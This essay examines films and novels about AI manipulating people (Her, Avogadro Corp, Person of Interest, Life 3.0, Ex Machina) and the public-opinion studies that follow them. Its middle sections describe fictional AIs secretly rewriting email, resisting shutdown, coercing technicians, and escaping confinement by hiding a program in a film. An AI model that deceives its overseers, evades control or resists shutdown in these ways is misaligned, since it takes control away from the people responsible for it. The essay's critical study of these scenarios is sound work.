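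Most of what attaches Theodore to Samantha is harmless. She makes him laugh and gets his book published, which are good reasons to enjoy her company. Her silence about the others is harder to defend. She knows he believes he is the only one, and for several weeks she doesn't correct him, much as Ava says nothing when Caleb describes how they will leave the house together. But Samantha has been trying to work out how to tell him, and when he asks, she tells him exactly how many others there are.

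Elements Software is a more likely manipulator. It asks a lonely customer about his relationship with his mother, and after he complains about her, it supplies a voice that gives him the attention he missed. Jonze tells the audience very little about the company, so viewers can't know whether it wanted customers to fall in love or only to have better-organized email.

Jollimore is more worried about what Theodore is getting. A lover who only pretended to have feelings might give you a pleasant life, but you would be missing something you badly wanted, whether or not you ever found out. Jollimore argues that nobody can tell whether Samantha is conscious, because the film reveals almost nothing about how she works and there is no adequate theory of consciousness. He recommends treating such a machine well, in case it can suffer, and not getting romantically involved with it. He also thinks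 Theodore is probably deceiving himself. That doesn't follow if Samantha may well be conscious, unless self-deception just means being surer than the evidence allows. Theodore isn't always so sure, though. He tells his friend Amy that Samantha might be faking her pleasure in sex.

*An Off the Couch Discussion of the Film Her*, from the Boston Psychoanalytic Society and Institute, compares Theodore's early feelings to what Freud called transference love, in which a patient idealises the analyst and brings feelings from earlier relationships into the treatment. This can happen without the analyst seducing the patient, but the profession still holds analysts responsible for how they respond and forbids them to start an affair. By that standard, Samantha and her makers could owe Theodore something even if they never manipulated him.

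Because Samantha has so many lovers, she can hurt many people at once, whereas a human heartbreaker hurts a few, one after another. The number doesn't settle whether she manipulates any one of them. When the operating systems leave, Theodore's neighbour Amy loses a close friend on the same night that he loses Samantha, and presumably many other people in the city lose one too.

### Why people still bring up *Her*

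In May 2024 OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that people could talk to aloud through ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the word "her". Many listeners thought that one of the voices, called Sky, sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who plays Samantha in the film. Johansson had turned down the company's offer to use her voice, and OpenAI withdrew Sky within days. The film was an odd choice for publicity, since Samantha leaves her user at the end.

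*Her* is also useful to people who worry about persuasive AI because it needs few assumptions and doesn't require anyone to build a scheming machine or lock one up. A company sells a pleasant product, and soon a single system has the trust of hundreds of people who would do a good deal to keep it. The Omegas in *Life 3.0* spend about two years earning that kind of trust before they use it. Samantha could have got her 641 lovers to vote for somebody or run a few errands just by asking.

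Jonze never shows Samantha trying this, though, so the film doesn't show how well it would work. Theodore loves Samantha, but he sometimes resists her even in private matters. When she arranges for a human stranger to stand in for her in bed, he reluctantly goes along, then gets upset, and the woman leaves.

Samantha in *Her* isn't quite an exception to Bostrom's argument that most goals make an AI want more resources and a secure existence. The operating systems themselves write the upgrade that made Theodore panic, apparently without asking anyone. It lets them run without matter, which must make them very hard to switch off. In a different film this would be the machines' escape, but here they want nothing from the people they leave behind.

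### Helpers who don't know whom they are helping

When Samantha proofreads Theodore's letters, she marks her corrections in red so that he can see them. In William Hertling's novel *Avogadro Corp* (2011), a program called ELOPe rewrites people's email without showing them its changes. It does this to recruit helpers, people who do for an AI what it can't do for itself, whether or not they love it or even know that it exists.

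In *Avogadro Corp*, David Ryan works at a search and email company that Mal Warwick on Books' *Cautionary tale about artificial intelligence* identifies as Google. He designs ELOPe to help people write more convincing messages. When the project is about to lose its funding, he hides an instruction in the software to save it. According to Powell's synopsis, his team is delighted to receive extra servers and programmers until they realise that an AI is manipulating them. By then it is redirecting company money, moving staff around and arming itself. Portland Book Review's *Avogadro Corp* notes that the AI will even commit murder to avoid a shutdown.

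ELOPe offers its helpers nothing of its own. A manager approves some servers because a colleague appears to have made a sensible request. He is free to refuse, but he doesn't know that anything about the request is unusual, and if he does refuse, the program can reword it or try somebody else. ELOPe would be no more sinister than a speechwriter if the sender had seen and approved the new wording, but the sender hasn't, so the program is deceiving both the sender and the recipient.

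Hertling also solves a problem that Barrat left open, which is that the Busy Child has to persuade guards it knows little about. ELOPe handles the whole company's mail, so it can learn what each manager tends to agree to. But two managers who discussed a request over lunch might discover that one of them never wrote the email the other received.

In *The Lost Kickstarter Campaign* (2014), Hertling recalls that somebody challenged him to describe how an AI could be born, and that he based his answer on known programming techniques. ELOPe, his fictional AI, can resist being switched off without fearing death, because it has an instruction to keep a project going and the project would stop if someone shut ELOPe down.

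The television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) also has unwitting helpers. The programmer Harold Finch has built a surveillance system called the Machine, which predicts terrorist attacks for the US government. He made it delete its memories every night to stop it from becoming too independent. In the second season he learns that the Machine has invented a businessman called Ernest Thornhill and set up a company in his name. Its employees spend their days typing in pages of code, which are the memories the Machine prints out before it loses them. The typists earn an ordinary wage, can resign whenever they like, and do not suspect that their work matters to anybody.

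The Machine's rival, Samaritan, recruits some of its people with a game. In the 2014 episode "Nautilus", a gifted student named Claire Mahoney follows a trail of difficult puzzles across New York without knowing who set them. Finch tries to talk her out of it, but she wants to find out what is at the end and accepts Samaritan's protection.

Tegmark used a similar idea three years later in *Life 3.0*, as another way for Prometheus to escape from the Omegas. After watching one of Prometheus's films, Fred notices that the first letters of the lines in the closing credits spell out a message telling him to look for another in the dialogue. He rewatches the film, typing the first letter of every sentence, and two hours later he has 200 words of instructions. They begin by asking him to tell nobody, because the first person to solve the riddle will win a big prize.

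The instructions explain how to extract a program that Prometheus has hidden in the film as imperceptible noise in the pictures and sound. Fred's programming is rusty, so this takes him until the next day. The program is an enjoyable game, and after four hours of play he receives more than $10,000 in bitcoin. Meanwhile, the program uses his computer to break into others, and through them it sets Prometheus free. Prometheus earns the money for Fred's winnings on the hacked computers, and over the following weeks it sends him more games and prizes so that he stays busy and keeps his promise. It also replaces the film with a version without clues.

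Nobody threatens Fred, who could have gone to bed, and he receives the money he was promised. He keeps quiet because he thinks he is following the rules of a contest, so Prometheus isn't quite bribing him for his silence. But he thought he was only agreeing to play a game, so he had no chance to refuse to release a superintelligence.

Prometheus chose Steve after studying him closely, but it doesn't need to know anything about Fred. It can leave the clue where millions of people will see it and wait for one to respond. If the films sell 200 million views a day, as the Omegas' income would suggest, and one viewer in 50 million responds, four people will respond each day. This method also gets around the safeguard of having several guards watch one another, because Fred doesn't work for the Omegas.

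The Omegas could also find any clue that a viewer could find. Tegmark suggests that Prometheus could release increasingly obvious clues until somebody noticed, but each would raise the chance that the wrong person noticed first. People who enjoy puzzles also love to discuss them online, and a single solver who cared more about showing off than about the prize could give the clue away.

### Helpers who know

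Finch's own team in *Person of Interest* knows that it works for an AI. Finch recruits John Reese, a former CIA officer who has been drinking and living rough since the death of a woman he loved, by offering him a job and a purpose. The Machine gives them the Social Security numbers of people who will soon be involved in violent crimes, but they have to find out whether each person is the victim or the killer. Finch designed the Machine to reveal so little because he was afraid of what people would do with more information. Root, a hacker and contract killer who joins them later, regards the Machine almost as a god and follows the instructions it gives through her earpiece, often without knowing the reason.

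The Machine's helpers in *Person of Interest* can refuse what it asks. In the 2014 episode "Death Benefit", it sends them the number of a congressman whose support will help Samaritan gain access to the government's surveillance feeds. They come to believe that the Machine wants them to kill him. Finch won't allow it, and the Machine does nothing to force them. The congressman lives, and Samaritan comes online soon afterwards. This is one of the few stories of the decade in which a helper's refusal changes the outcome, in this case for the worse.

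Samaritan never has to persuade John Greer, the former British spy who gets it most of its power. Greer recruits the leader of a violent anti-surveillance group through anonymous messages and secretly builds the group up. He then arranges a bombing and lets the group take the blame. Frightened officials give Samaritan the surveillance feeds. When Samaritan asks Greer for his commands, he asks what *its* commands are. As with the Omegas, humans do the deceiving, but Greer does it to put the AI in charge.

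Jonathan Nolan, who created the series, later created *Westworld* with Lisa Joy. In its first season (2016), Maeve Millay is a robot who runs a brothel in a Wild West theme park, where visitors kill robots for fun and technicians repair them. She wakes on the repair table and starts talking to Felix, a junior technician who has been secretly teaching himself to program. She gets a customer to kill her so that she can see Felix again. He explains what she is and shows her around the building.

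Maeve treats Felix as a person worth talking to, which his colleagues rarely do, and he seems to feel sorry for her. His colleague Sylvester wants to report her, so she threatens him with a blade and says she will tell his employers about his misuse of the robots. Under this pressure, the two men raise her intelligence from 14 to the maximum of 20. She later tells them that she has died so often that death no longer frightens her, and that she will kill them if they don't help.

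Maeve coerces Sylvester, but Felix's case is less simple. When she has to shut down for another upgrade, Sylvester tells Felix to wipe her mind while she is off, but Felix doesn't. She wakes up, cuts Sylvester's throat, and then has Felix seal the wound. Felix may have been frightened of her too, but he chose not to get rid of her during the few minutes when he could have done it safely.

In the last episode a programmer named Bernard looks at Maeve's code and finds that someone has programmed her to escape and to recruit helpers. She refuses to believe him. If he is right, that person recruited Maeve too, and her skill at handling technicians may come partly from the programming. She boards the train out of the park but gets off to look for her daughter, which doesn't seem to be part of the plan.

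In *Transcendence* (2014), recruitment goes beyond persuasion to physical control. The uploaded scientist, Will Caster, relies on his widow, Evelyn, who buys land and builds him a data centre in a desert town because she believes he is her husband. Sick and injured people then come to him for a cure. He heals them with microscopic machines that also let him control their bodies, so he no longer needs to persuade them.

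The writers of these stories often choose lonely targets. Evelyn and Steve have each lost a spouse, Theodore is getting divorced, Reese is in mourning and Caleb has no family. Their loneliness makes each plot easier to believe, but it leaves open how well the same AI would do with a contented person who has friends to consult. ELOPe's managers and Fred don't have to be lonely or trust a machine for the manipulation to work. In the takeover stories, persuasion mostly gets the AI access to something, and the AI needs other means to turn that access into freedom or power.

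| Work | Target | Means of influence | Does the AI act for itself? | What else the plot needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Avogadro Corp* | Managers and staff | Secretly rewritten email | Yes, following its designer's hidden instruction | Control of the company's mail; later, weapons |
| *Person of Interest* | Finch's team; Samaritan's recruits | Purpose, wages, puzzles, protection | Samaritan does; the Machine mostly serves Finch's aims | Mass surveillance, a staged bombing, gunmen |
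| *Her* | Theodore and 641 others | Attachment | Yes, but it seeks no power | An upgrade that lets the systems leave |
| *Transcendence* | Evelyn; the sick and injured | Love, cures | Apparently, though partly for Evelyn's sake | Stock-market profits, microscopic machines |
| *Ex Machina* | Caleb | Friendship, attraction, pity | Yes | Nathan's mistakes, Kyoko and a knife |
| *Westworld*, season one | Felix and Sylvester | Sympathy, threats | Unclear, because someone scripted the escape | Power to command other robots; gunfights |
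| *Life 3.0*, opening story | Customers and voters | Films, news, lessons, jobs | No, the Omegas direct it | A monopoly, bribes, coups |
| *Life 3.0*, Steve | One grieving employee | A simulation of his dead wife | Yes | An outdated laptop and a second software flaw |
| *Life 3.0*, Fred | Any viewer who likes puzzles | A game with prize money | Yes | A program hidden in a film; hacked computers |

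## When a story is treated as evidence

Caleb, Steve and Fred all do what an AI wants, but Alex Garland and Max Tegmark invented them and the machines that fool them, so they are not real examples of successful manipulation.

Fictional evidence is an invented event that someone treats as showing what is likely in reality. *Generalization from fictional evidence*, a short entry on the website LessWrong, traces the term to a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2003. He set out the argument in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He complained that more than half the time, people responded to the subject of advanced AI by mentioning the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. In his first draft he wrote that some of them defended their use of "the example", and he left the slip in to make the point that *The Matrix* isn't an example of anything.

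### How the mistake happens

People who make this mistake usually know the film is fiction. As Yudkowsky points out, *Terminator* fans didn't hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, when the machines were due to start a nuclear war. But if you suggest building a very smart AI, people ask whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, much as they might ask about a war on Alpha Centauri. Yudkowsky once did something similar. When somebody cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as a sign that linking brains to computers wouldn't add much intelligence, he replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, and then questioned what he was saying.

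A story is unreliable evidence partly because its author picks the outcome for the sake of the plot. Bostrom, quoted by Yudkowsky, remarks that sudden extinction may be much more likely than humanity fighting off an army of robots, but wouldn't be much fun to watch. Plots about manipulation have a similar bias. *Ex Machina* would have ended within half an hour if Caleb had reported Ava's first warning to Nathan at dinner and gone home.

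An author also has to choose one version of events where a forecaster could admit to not knowing. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which the hero's weapon is a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, a crowbar with 20 per cent and a black disc from Stonehenge with 45 per cent. Nobody would read a whole novel like that, so novelists choose one weapon and describe it. Readers then remember a single clear sequence of events and forget the alternatives.

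Detail can make a story seem more likely while making it less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave the higher probability, which can't be right, because relations could also be suspended without an invasion. *Burdensome details* attributes such answers to the representativeness heuristic, a habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits our picture of the world.

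Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018), in *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, defend people who answer this way. The second group of forecasters had a hint that the first group lacked, and someone who hadn't thought of Poland might reasonably become more worried on hearing of it. A story can also legitimately raise your estimate by bringing up a route you had overlooked, but your estimate shouldn't keep rising with every further detail about that route.

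Stories also affect which questions people ask. Yudkowsky objects that anyone who starts by asking whether AIs will put us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has picked one possibility out of an enormous number for no reason. He measures this in bits of evidence, each of which doubles the odds, so about 20 bits would raise a one-in-a-million possibility to an even chance. He reckons that the capsules would need 98 bits before they were worth discussing, and only a handful more to become nearly certain. Most of the evidence is therefore needed to decide which possibilities to consider, and people who start from the film have made that choice without any. Someone who starts from *Ex Machina* will ask whether a beautiful robot could seduce its evaluator, and may never ask what would happen if people got used to taking a machine's advice.

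### Multiplying the odds

Steve's story breaks down into five steps. The odds for each step are invented but fairly generous, and they apply only if all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Chance of this step | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus identifies Steve and builds a convincing copy of his wife | 90% | 90% |
| Steve answers her and turns on the camera | 80% | 72% |
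| He tells nobody before the next night | 80% | 58% |
| He brings in her laptop and takes it home again, and nobody stops him | 70% | 40% |
| Both the laptop and the terminal's computer have flaws that Prometheus can exploit | 80% | 32% |

Every step is much more likely than not, but the whole plot fails about two times in three. Most readers probably don't notice this, because each event leads naturally to the next. The table's figures also apply only if somebody has built a superintelligence, confined it and given it a reason to leave.

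But Steve is only one of the ways Prometheus could escape. The table leaves out the birthday shirt and the wedding dress because the escape doesn't depend on them, and the general claim that a confined AI would escape somehow doesn't depend on Steve either. To estimate how likely that claim is, you have to combine the chances of all the routes. Tegmark describes several others. Fred might solve the puzzle, a film file might attack the computer that plays it, or Prometheus might fake a hardware fault so that the Omegas remove a drive for testing. If those three routes and Steve's were independent and each had a 32 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 79 per cent.

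That figure is too high, because the routes aren't independent. If Steve had told his colleagues that his dead wife was on the screen, they might well have switched Prometheus off before it could try anything else. All the routes also rely on the same starting assumptions. If there is only a one in ten chance that anyone will ever be in the Omegas' position, the total can't exceed 10 per cent, however many routes a writer thinks of. A writer can make almost anything look likely by listing enough alternatives, or unlikely by listing enough steps.

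The second trick has fooled professionals. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* notes that in August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages, each of which he gave Trump at most an even chance of passing. By late March Trump had passed four, so on Silver's figures he still had at most a 25 per cent chance, while prediction markets gave him 75 per cent. People who reason this way tend to forget that somebody who has passed the early stages is probably stronger than they thought. They also tend to overlook ways of skipping a stage and to choose middling probabilities, which shrink quickly when multiplied. The table may have the first of these faults, because a man who has already broken the rules to see his wife might be much more than 80 per cent likely to keep quiet about it.

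Yudkowsky calls this way of estimating a "doomed methodology". That seems too harsh, since the rule for multiplying is correct and the exercise at least shows which steps matter. A particular takeover plot is nearly always less likely than it feels, but we can infer very little from that about the chance of a takeover by some other route.

### Irresistible speeches that nobody has to write

Writers can give their characters abilities they don't have themselves. A novelist who barely knows the rules of chess can write that her heroine beat the world champion in 20 moves, and few readers will expect her to describe the game. Tegmark does something similar when Steve hesitates to turn on the camera. Tegmark reports a couple of things the simulated wife tells Steve, but then he adds, "She was remarkably persuasive", and Steve turns it on.

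Tegmark also decides how Steve reacts. He could have had Steve pull out the plug instead, but neither version would show what a real widower would do. Similarly, Finch's refusal to kill the congressman in *Person of Interest* is no evidence that people can resist a machine. Yudkowsky tried to avoid this problem in his AI-box experiment by using a real gatekeeper, who could say no.

Garland, unlike Tegmark, wrote out most of what his machine says, so viewers can judge it. Viewers who wanted Ava to escape learned that her words, spoken with that face, worked on them. But a human wrote the words and a human actress spoke them. Any speech in a script is one that a person could write, so no scene can demonstrate superhuman persuasion. If a speech is supposed to be better than a person could write, the writer can only tell us so.

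Speed is a partial exception, because a character can be much quicker than its author. Garland could spend weeks on a reply that Ava gives in a second. A machine that always answered as well as a good screenwriter does after a month of revisions would be a formidable talker. But Garland also knew exactly what would move Caleb, because he invented the character.

Such scenes are more useful as reminders that an AI might not need superhuman persuasion. The evidence for that comes from ordinary swindlers, who succeed with lonely and grieving people every day, rather than from the scenes.

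### What scenarios are for

Before the Steve story, Tegmark briefly argues that an AI takeover should be taken seriously because human-level AI may be possible, it could probably design something smarter than itself, and humans came to dominate other animals by outsmarting them. He finds this sort of argument "frustratingly vague", so he adds detailed plots and invites readers to look for flaws in them. He doesn't offer these plots as forecasts, and thinks they mainly show how little anybody knows about what will happen. He shares some of Yudkowsky's worry about films, because he thinks the *Terminator* story distracts people from the real risks.

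Tegmark's other purpose is to get people to choose. He would rather ask what *should* happen, and considers it a mistake to ask what will happen as if humans had no say in it. In an August 2017 Future of Life Institute podcast, he said that people almost inadvertently obsess about gloomy futures and need positive visions too, and that the conversation "can't just be left to tech nerds like myself". A story is a good way to include everyone else, because most people would find it easier to discuss whether they would want the Omegas in charge than to discuss the concentration of power under rapid technological change.

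Stories can also expose a hidden assumption in a safety plan. The Omegas think films are safe to release because people can understand them, but Fred's story shows that a film can carry a message its screeners don't notice. The point holds even though Fred is invented and his adventure is unlikely, because anyone can check that data can be hidden in a video file, and people have been hiding it that way for decades. A security team can use the story to decide where to look.

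Philosophers have defended this use of fiction. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) cites two of the standard works. Darko Suvin argued in 1979 that science fiction makes familiar assumptions look strange so that readers can examine them, and Roy Sorensen argued in 1992 that imaginary cases can give insight as well as illustrate what we already know. The paper takes ideas from fiction but tests them only against evidence from elsewhere, so that "no step of the argument rests on narrative". The same approach seems about right for takeover stories.

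Some thought experiments prove something by themselves. Galileo asked readers to imagine tying a light stone to a heavy one. If heavier things fall faster, the light stone should slow the heavy one down. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone alone, so it should also fall faster. Readers can find the contradiction without doing the experiment or taking Galileo's word for the result. The philosopher of science John Norton thinks that all good thought experiments are really arguments, with picturesque details that the conclusion doesn't need. Steve's story doesn't work this way, because he could leave the camera off without any contradiction.

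Tegmark sometimes treats his own story as evidence. After describing Prometheus's takeover of the world, he writes that "we saw" it control humans in various ways, and that people who disliked this couldn't simply switch it off. He also answers those who claim that machines can't have goals by saying we saw how goal-oriented Prometheus was. But these events are fictional, as is the loss of hardware by Vinge's character. A heat-seeking missile, which Tegmark mentions in the podcast to make a point about consciousness, would have been a better answer because it is a real machine.

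Some critics extend the complaint to warnings in general. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes warnings from Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton as "sociotechnical fictions" that borrow the authority of science and draw attention away from urgent problems. The warnings may well compete with other problems for attention, but a prediction isn't a fiction just because it concerns the future. Bostrom also gives premises that people can dispute, as Ernest Davis did.

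### What is argued and what is stipulated

To stipulate something is to lay it down as true without giving a reason. Readers can identify what an author has stipulated by imagining the scene going the other way and checking what else would have to change. If Steve left the camera off, nothing else in Tegmark's world would have to change, so the success of the persuasion is stipulated. The laptop's weakness has a reason behind it, because if the laptop were secure, Tegmark would have to explain how software that hadn't been updated since its owner died had no known flaws.

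Tegmark makes a much more careful case for the hacking in his story than for the persuasion. In the version where a film file attacks a computer, he explains that a player copies pieces of the film into memory next to its own program. If the player doesn't check their size, a piece that is too large can overwrite part of the program with the hacker's instructions. He points out that people have found an embarrassingly long series of such flaws in popular players. This evidence comes from real software and doesn't depend on the Prometheus story. He gives no comparable record of people being persuaded by a simulation of a dead relative to bring equipment into a secure building.

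Some parts of Tegmark's opening story are better supported than others. It is easy to believe that people would watch excellent free news. To support the idea that entertainment can change attitudes, Tegmark says that sympathetic minority characters helped the civil rights and gay rights movements, which historians can check. But for his "persuasion sequences" he relies mostly on Prometheus's skill as a teacher, and a student can understand a lesson perfectly without agreeing with it. He also largely stipulates how Prometheus became so capable. Hanson searched the book for the argument and found that much of it came down to Tegmark's suspicion that there are simpler ways to build a thinking machine than the one evolution found.

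In *Ex Machina*, Garland stipulates that Ava can spot a lie about a favourite colour, but he doesn't entirely stipulate Caleb's decision to help her. To make Caleb refuse, he would have had to change quite a lot else, such as giving Caleb a family to phone or making Nathan kinder.

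## What the public took from the stories

A story can change people's beliefs without giving them any evidence. When the change comes from being absorbed in the story, psychologists call it narrative persuasion. According to *Empowering Stories*, a paper on how strong heroes affect readers, narrative persuasion works through different mechanisms from ordinary argument, and stories sometimes persuade better than other formats.

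According to the best-known theory, the effect comes from transportation, the feeling of having left your surroundings for the world of the story. *The Power of the Picture*, a study of how films hold attention, traces this feeling to empathizing with the characters and imagining the plot. Researchers usually measure transportation with a questionnaire that the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock devised in 2000. After the story, people answer questions such as how much they wanted to know the ending and whether they could picture the scene. Other questionnaires measure identification, or seeing events from a character's point of view.

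Green and Brock had people read "Murder at the Mall", in which a psychiatric patient kills a little girl. Readers who were more absorbed in the story agreed more with beliefs it suggests, such as that psychiatric patients should have less freedom. Some of them may have been absorbed because they already held those beliefs.

After watching *Ex Machina*, a viewer who identifies with Caleb might become wary of charming machines, while one who identifies with Ava might want to free them. A survey that measured only viewers' fear of AI could miss both effects, because they might cancel out.

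The easiest way to study whether the film made people more afraid of manipulation by AI is to ask viewers whether it influenced them. Their answers show which films come to mind, but people are often wrong about where their opinions came from. A researcher could instead compare viewers with people who haven't seen the film. If the viewers are more afraid, the film may be the reason, but anxious people may also be keener to watch films about AI, or something else, such as age, may affect both. A Chinese survey, *Can science fiction engagement predict identification with all humanity?*, had the same limitation. To show that the film causes fear, the researcher has to assign people at random to watch it or something else. Even then, the results show only how one viewing affects people who didn't choose the film.

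### The films people mention

In 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a report on stories about AI. It drew on four workshops with more than 150 experts, and described the Terminator as the image of choice for many British news outlets covering AI safety. It also stated that the *Terminator* films had been shaping public perception since 1984, but the workshops didn't measure public perception. The experts discussed *Ex Machina* for its treatment of gender, and objected that the person who judges Ava's intelligence is a man whose main qualification is that he will be attracted to her.

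For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 British adults. When they asked people how they would describe AI to a friend, 622 answered, and a quarter of those mentioned robots. Only 14 mentioned fiction. Six named Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* and two named *The Terminator*, but nobody named *Ex Machina* or *Her*. The question wasn't about where people got their ideas, so films may have influenced the other 608 too.

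Films come up much more often in long interviews. For *Envisioning AI futures* (2026), Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 students of non-technical subjects in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. Fifty brought up science fiction without prompting. When asked to imagine a very bad future, many thought first of *Terminator*, and others mentioned *The Matrix* or the television series *Black Mirror*. Only eight students said science fiction hadn't influenced them, though seven of them had referred to it.

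Most of the students thought the films exaggerated real problems, and they tended to place the worst scenarios 100 to 200 years in the future. A few found the films so negative that they reacted by becoming more positive about AI.

These interviews support the objection that *Terminator*-style images dominate and that stories about manipulation reached few people. A story with a small audience can still spread through jokes and pictures to people who never see it. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." But the interviews show little sign that Ava or Prometheus spread this way, perhaps partly because a conversation that slowly changes someone's mind is harder to fit into a newspaper or a joke than a metal skeleton with red eyes. *Her* did come up, but as one of the few examples of a hopeful future.

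One student recalled films in which humans become emotionally attached to robots, but said she couldn't imagine a robot having that effect on her.

### Do viewers think differently?

Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, found a similar attitude in the United States. They surveyed 1,222 people in spring 2020, well before ChatGPT. When asked which images of AI came to mind, 527 people chose killer robots and 179 chose a romantic partner. Yet 54 per cent called the portrayal of AI in *Her* realistic, compared with 35 per cent for the *Terminator* films and 29 per cent for *The Matrix*. The survey asked about 15 works, not including *Ex Machina*, and only *Black Mirror* scored higher than *Her*.

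Only 20 per cent said they could develop affection for an AI or an emotional relationship with one, and 57 per cent said they couldn't. Some people apparently believed that a man like Theodore could fall in love with his computer but that they never would. People who believe that have little reason to be careful, but these respondents may have meant only that the technology in *Her* looked realistic.

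Nader and colleagues also compared people who thought entertainment generally portrays AI realistically with people who didn't. In their figures, about 42 per cent of the first group could imagine a relationship with an AI, against 15 per cent of the second. The gap was much smaller for the belief that AI could take over the world, at 24 per cent against 19 per cent. They report this as statistically significant, but a simple comparison of the counts they give would produce a gap that large by chance nearly one time in five. (Their test may have included people with no opinion about realism.)

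People who found the portrayals realistic were less likely to think AI could replace human jobs (54 per cent, compared with 69 per cent of others). Nader and colleagues suggest that this is because films are mostly about love and destruction, while the news covers jobs and privacy. That is plausible, but people's existing beliefs could also affect how realistic they find a film. Someone who already expects to get on well with machines, for example, may find *Her* more realistic. People who said they got their information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe in a takeover.

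Men were more likely than women to say they could have an emotional relationship with an AI. Nader and colleagues think films may be responsible, because many, including *Her* and *Ex Machina*, show men falling for female machines. They would need to know who had seen those films to test this.

Studies of film robots and attitudes to real ones give mixed results. Horstmann and Krämer (2019), in *Great Expectations?*, surveyed 433 people online and found that those who knew more fictional robots they considered bad were more likely to expect real robots to become a threat. Another study asked 379 Americans aged 60 to 86 to name up to three robot films. According to Mental Floss' *Movies May Ease Fear of Robots, Study Finds*, the films named most often ranged from *Forbidden Planet* (1956) to *WALL·E* (2008) and included *The Terminator*. People who recalled more robots had more positive attitudes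 to robots, and one of the researchers, quoted by Penn State, said this was true whatever the recalled robots were like. An earlier study, *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes*, found the same tendency using a checklist of twelve films.

Both results could be right, because a person can believe that robots may become dangerous and still want one to vacuum the house. It is also possible that people who like robots remember more of them.

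### What the experiments tested

Campaigners against autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using science fiction to frighten people. The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young tested this accusation in a survey of 1,000 Americans and described the results for Good Authority, a politics website. They varied whether the survey used the phrase "killer robots". They also asked people which science-fiction films they had seen, putting this question before the ones about the weapons for half the people and after them for the other half. Neither the phrase nor the reminder of the films made a significant difference to people's answers about the weapons overall.

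People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the most devoted fans were even more opposed if they were asked about films first. The order of the questions was random, so being reminded of the films probably did affect the fans. But how much science fiction people had watched was not randomly assigned, so its link to opposition may have some other cause. Carpenter has argued elsewhere that the campaigners channel an existing fear rather than create one.

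A story may matter politically by giving people a shared way to express a fear. The robot dog that the New York police acquired in 2020 reminded many residents of "Metalhead", an episode of *Black Mirror* in which similar machines hunt people. City Council members mentioned the resemblance when they denounced the robot, and the police contract ended in April 2021. But residents might have objected to a police robot anyway.

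Few experiments show people a whole film. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students, 41 of them women, to watch either *Robot & Frank* (2012), about an ageing jewel thief and the robot that looks after him, or a film from the same year about a man who says he has built a time machine. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer idea of what humanlike robots are. People with a clearer idea found such robots more relevant to themselves, and those who found them more relevant were more willing to buy or use one. The pattern held two weeks later. The random assignment supports the conclusion that the film made the idea clearer, but the other links are correlations, and the sample is small.

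The robot in *Robot & Frank* manipulates Frank into looking after himself by telling him that its owners will wipe its memory if it fails, much the same threat that moves Caleb to help Ava. It later admits that it said this only to make him cooperate. The students who watched this robot didn't become warier of such machines, judging by their willingness to use one, perhaps because the robot manipulates Frank for his own good. But Appel and colleagues didn't ask about manipulation, so the students might have become more alert to it while still wanting a robot.

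Other experiments suggest that the setting matters. Appel and colleagues describe earlier work in which people used information from a story to answer questions about the real world, but less so when the story was set in a fantastic world. If that applies here, *Ex Machina*, with its search engine and its house in the mountains, may be more persuasive than a story about a war in the far future. In a thesis, Naneva showed people identical robots that seemed either real or fictional, and people reported more positive attitudes when they thought the robots were real.

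Stories can also have unexpected effects. In three experiments, *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) found that dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence. It did not reduce their trust in politics, although many people had assumed it would. The assumption that *Life 3.0* made its readers distrust the media could also be wrong.

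None of these studies separates the effect of a plot about manipulation from that of a plot about robot violence. Researchers could do so by randomly assigning people to watch *Ex Machina*, *The Terminator* or a film without robots. Some weeks later, they could ask separately about the danger of machines attacking people and the danger of machines talking people into things. They would also need to ask the *Ex Machina* viewers whether they sided with Ava. *Life 3.0* would be easier to test, because an experimenter could give some people the opening story and others only Tegmark's general argument.

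### Fear of manipulation in the polls

Older polls mostly asked about jobs, or about machines gaining power. In a British poll that Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) reported, 60 per cent of people expected AI and robots to reduce the number of jobs within ten years, and 36 per cent thought AI threatened humanity's long-term survival. Cave and colleagues asked people about eight possible effects of AI. These five are the most relevant here:

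| What AI might do | Had heard of this | Were concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the need for people in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Let computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| Satisfy people so well that they prefer it to human company | 20% | 51% | 18% |
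| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% |

None of the eight was about manipulation. The second row would cover both the Terminator and Prometheus, since the question didn't say *how* computers might become more powerful. The fourth row is the closest to *Her*. Just as many people were concerned about it as about the first row, though far fewer had heard of it. People evidently don't need to know a story about a danger to worry about it when a survey describes it to them. (The first row is less clear than it should be, because it mixes jobs with relationships, as Cave and colleagues admit.)

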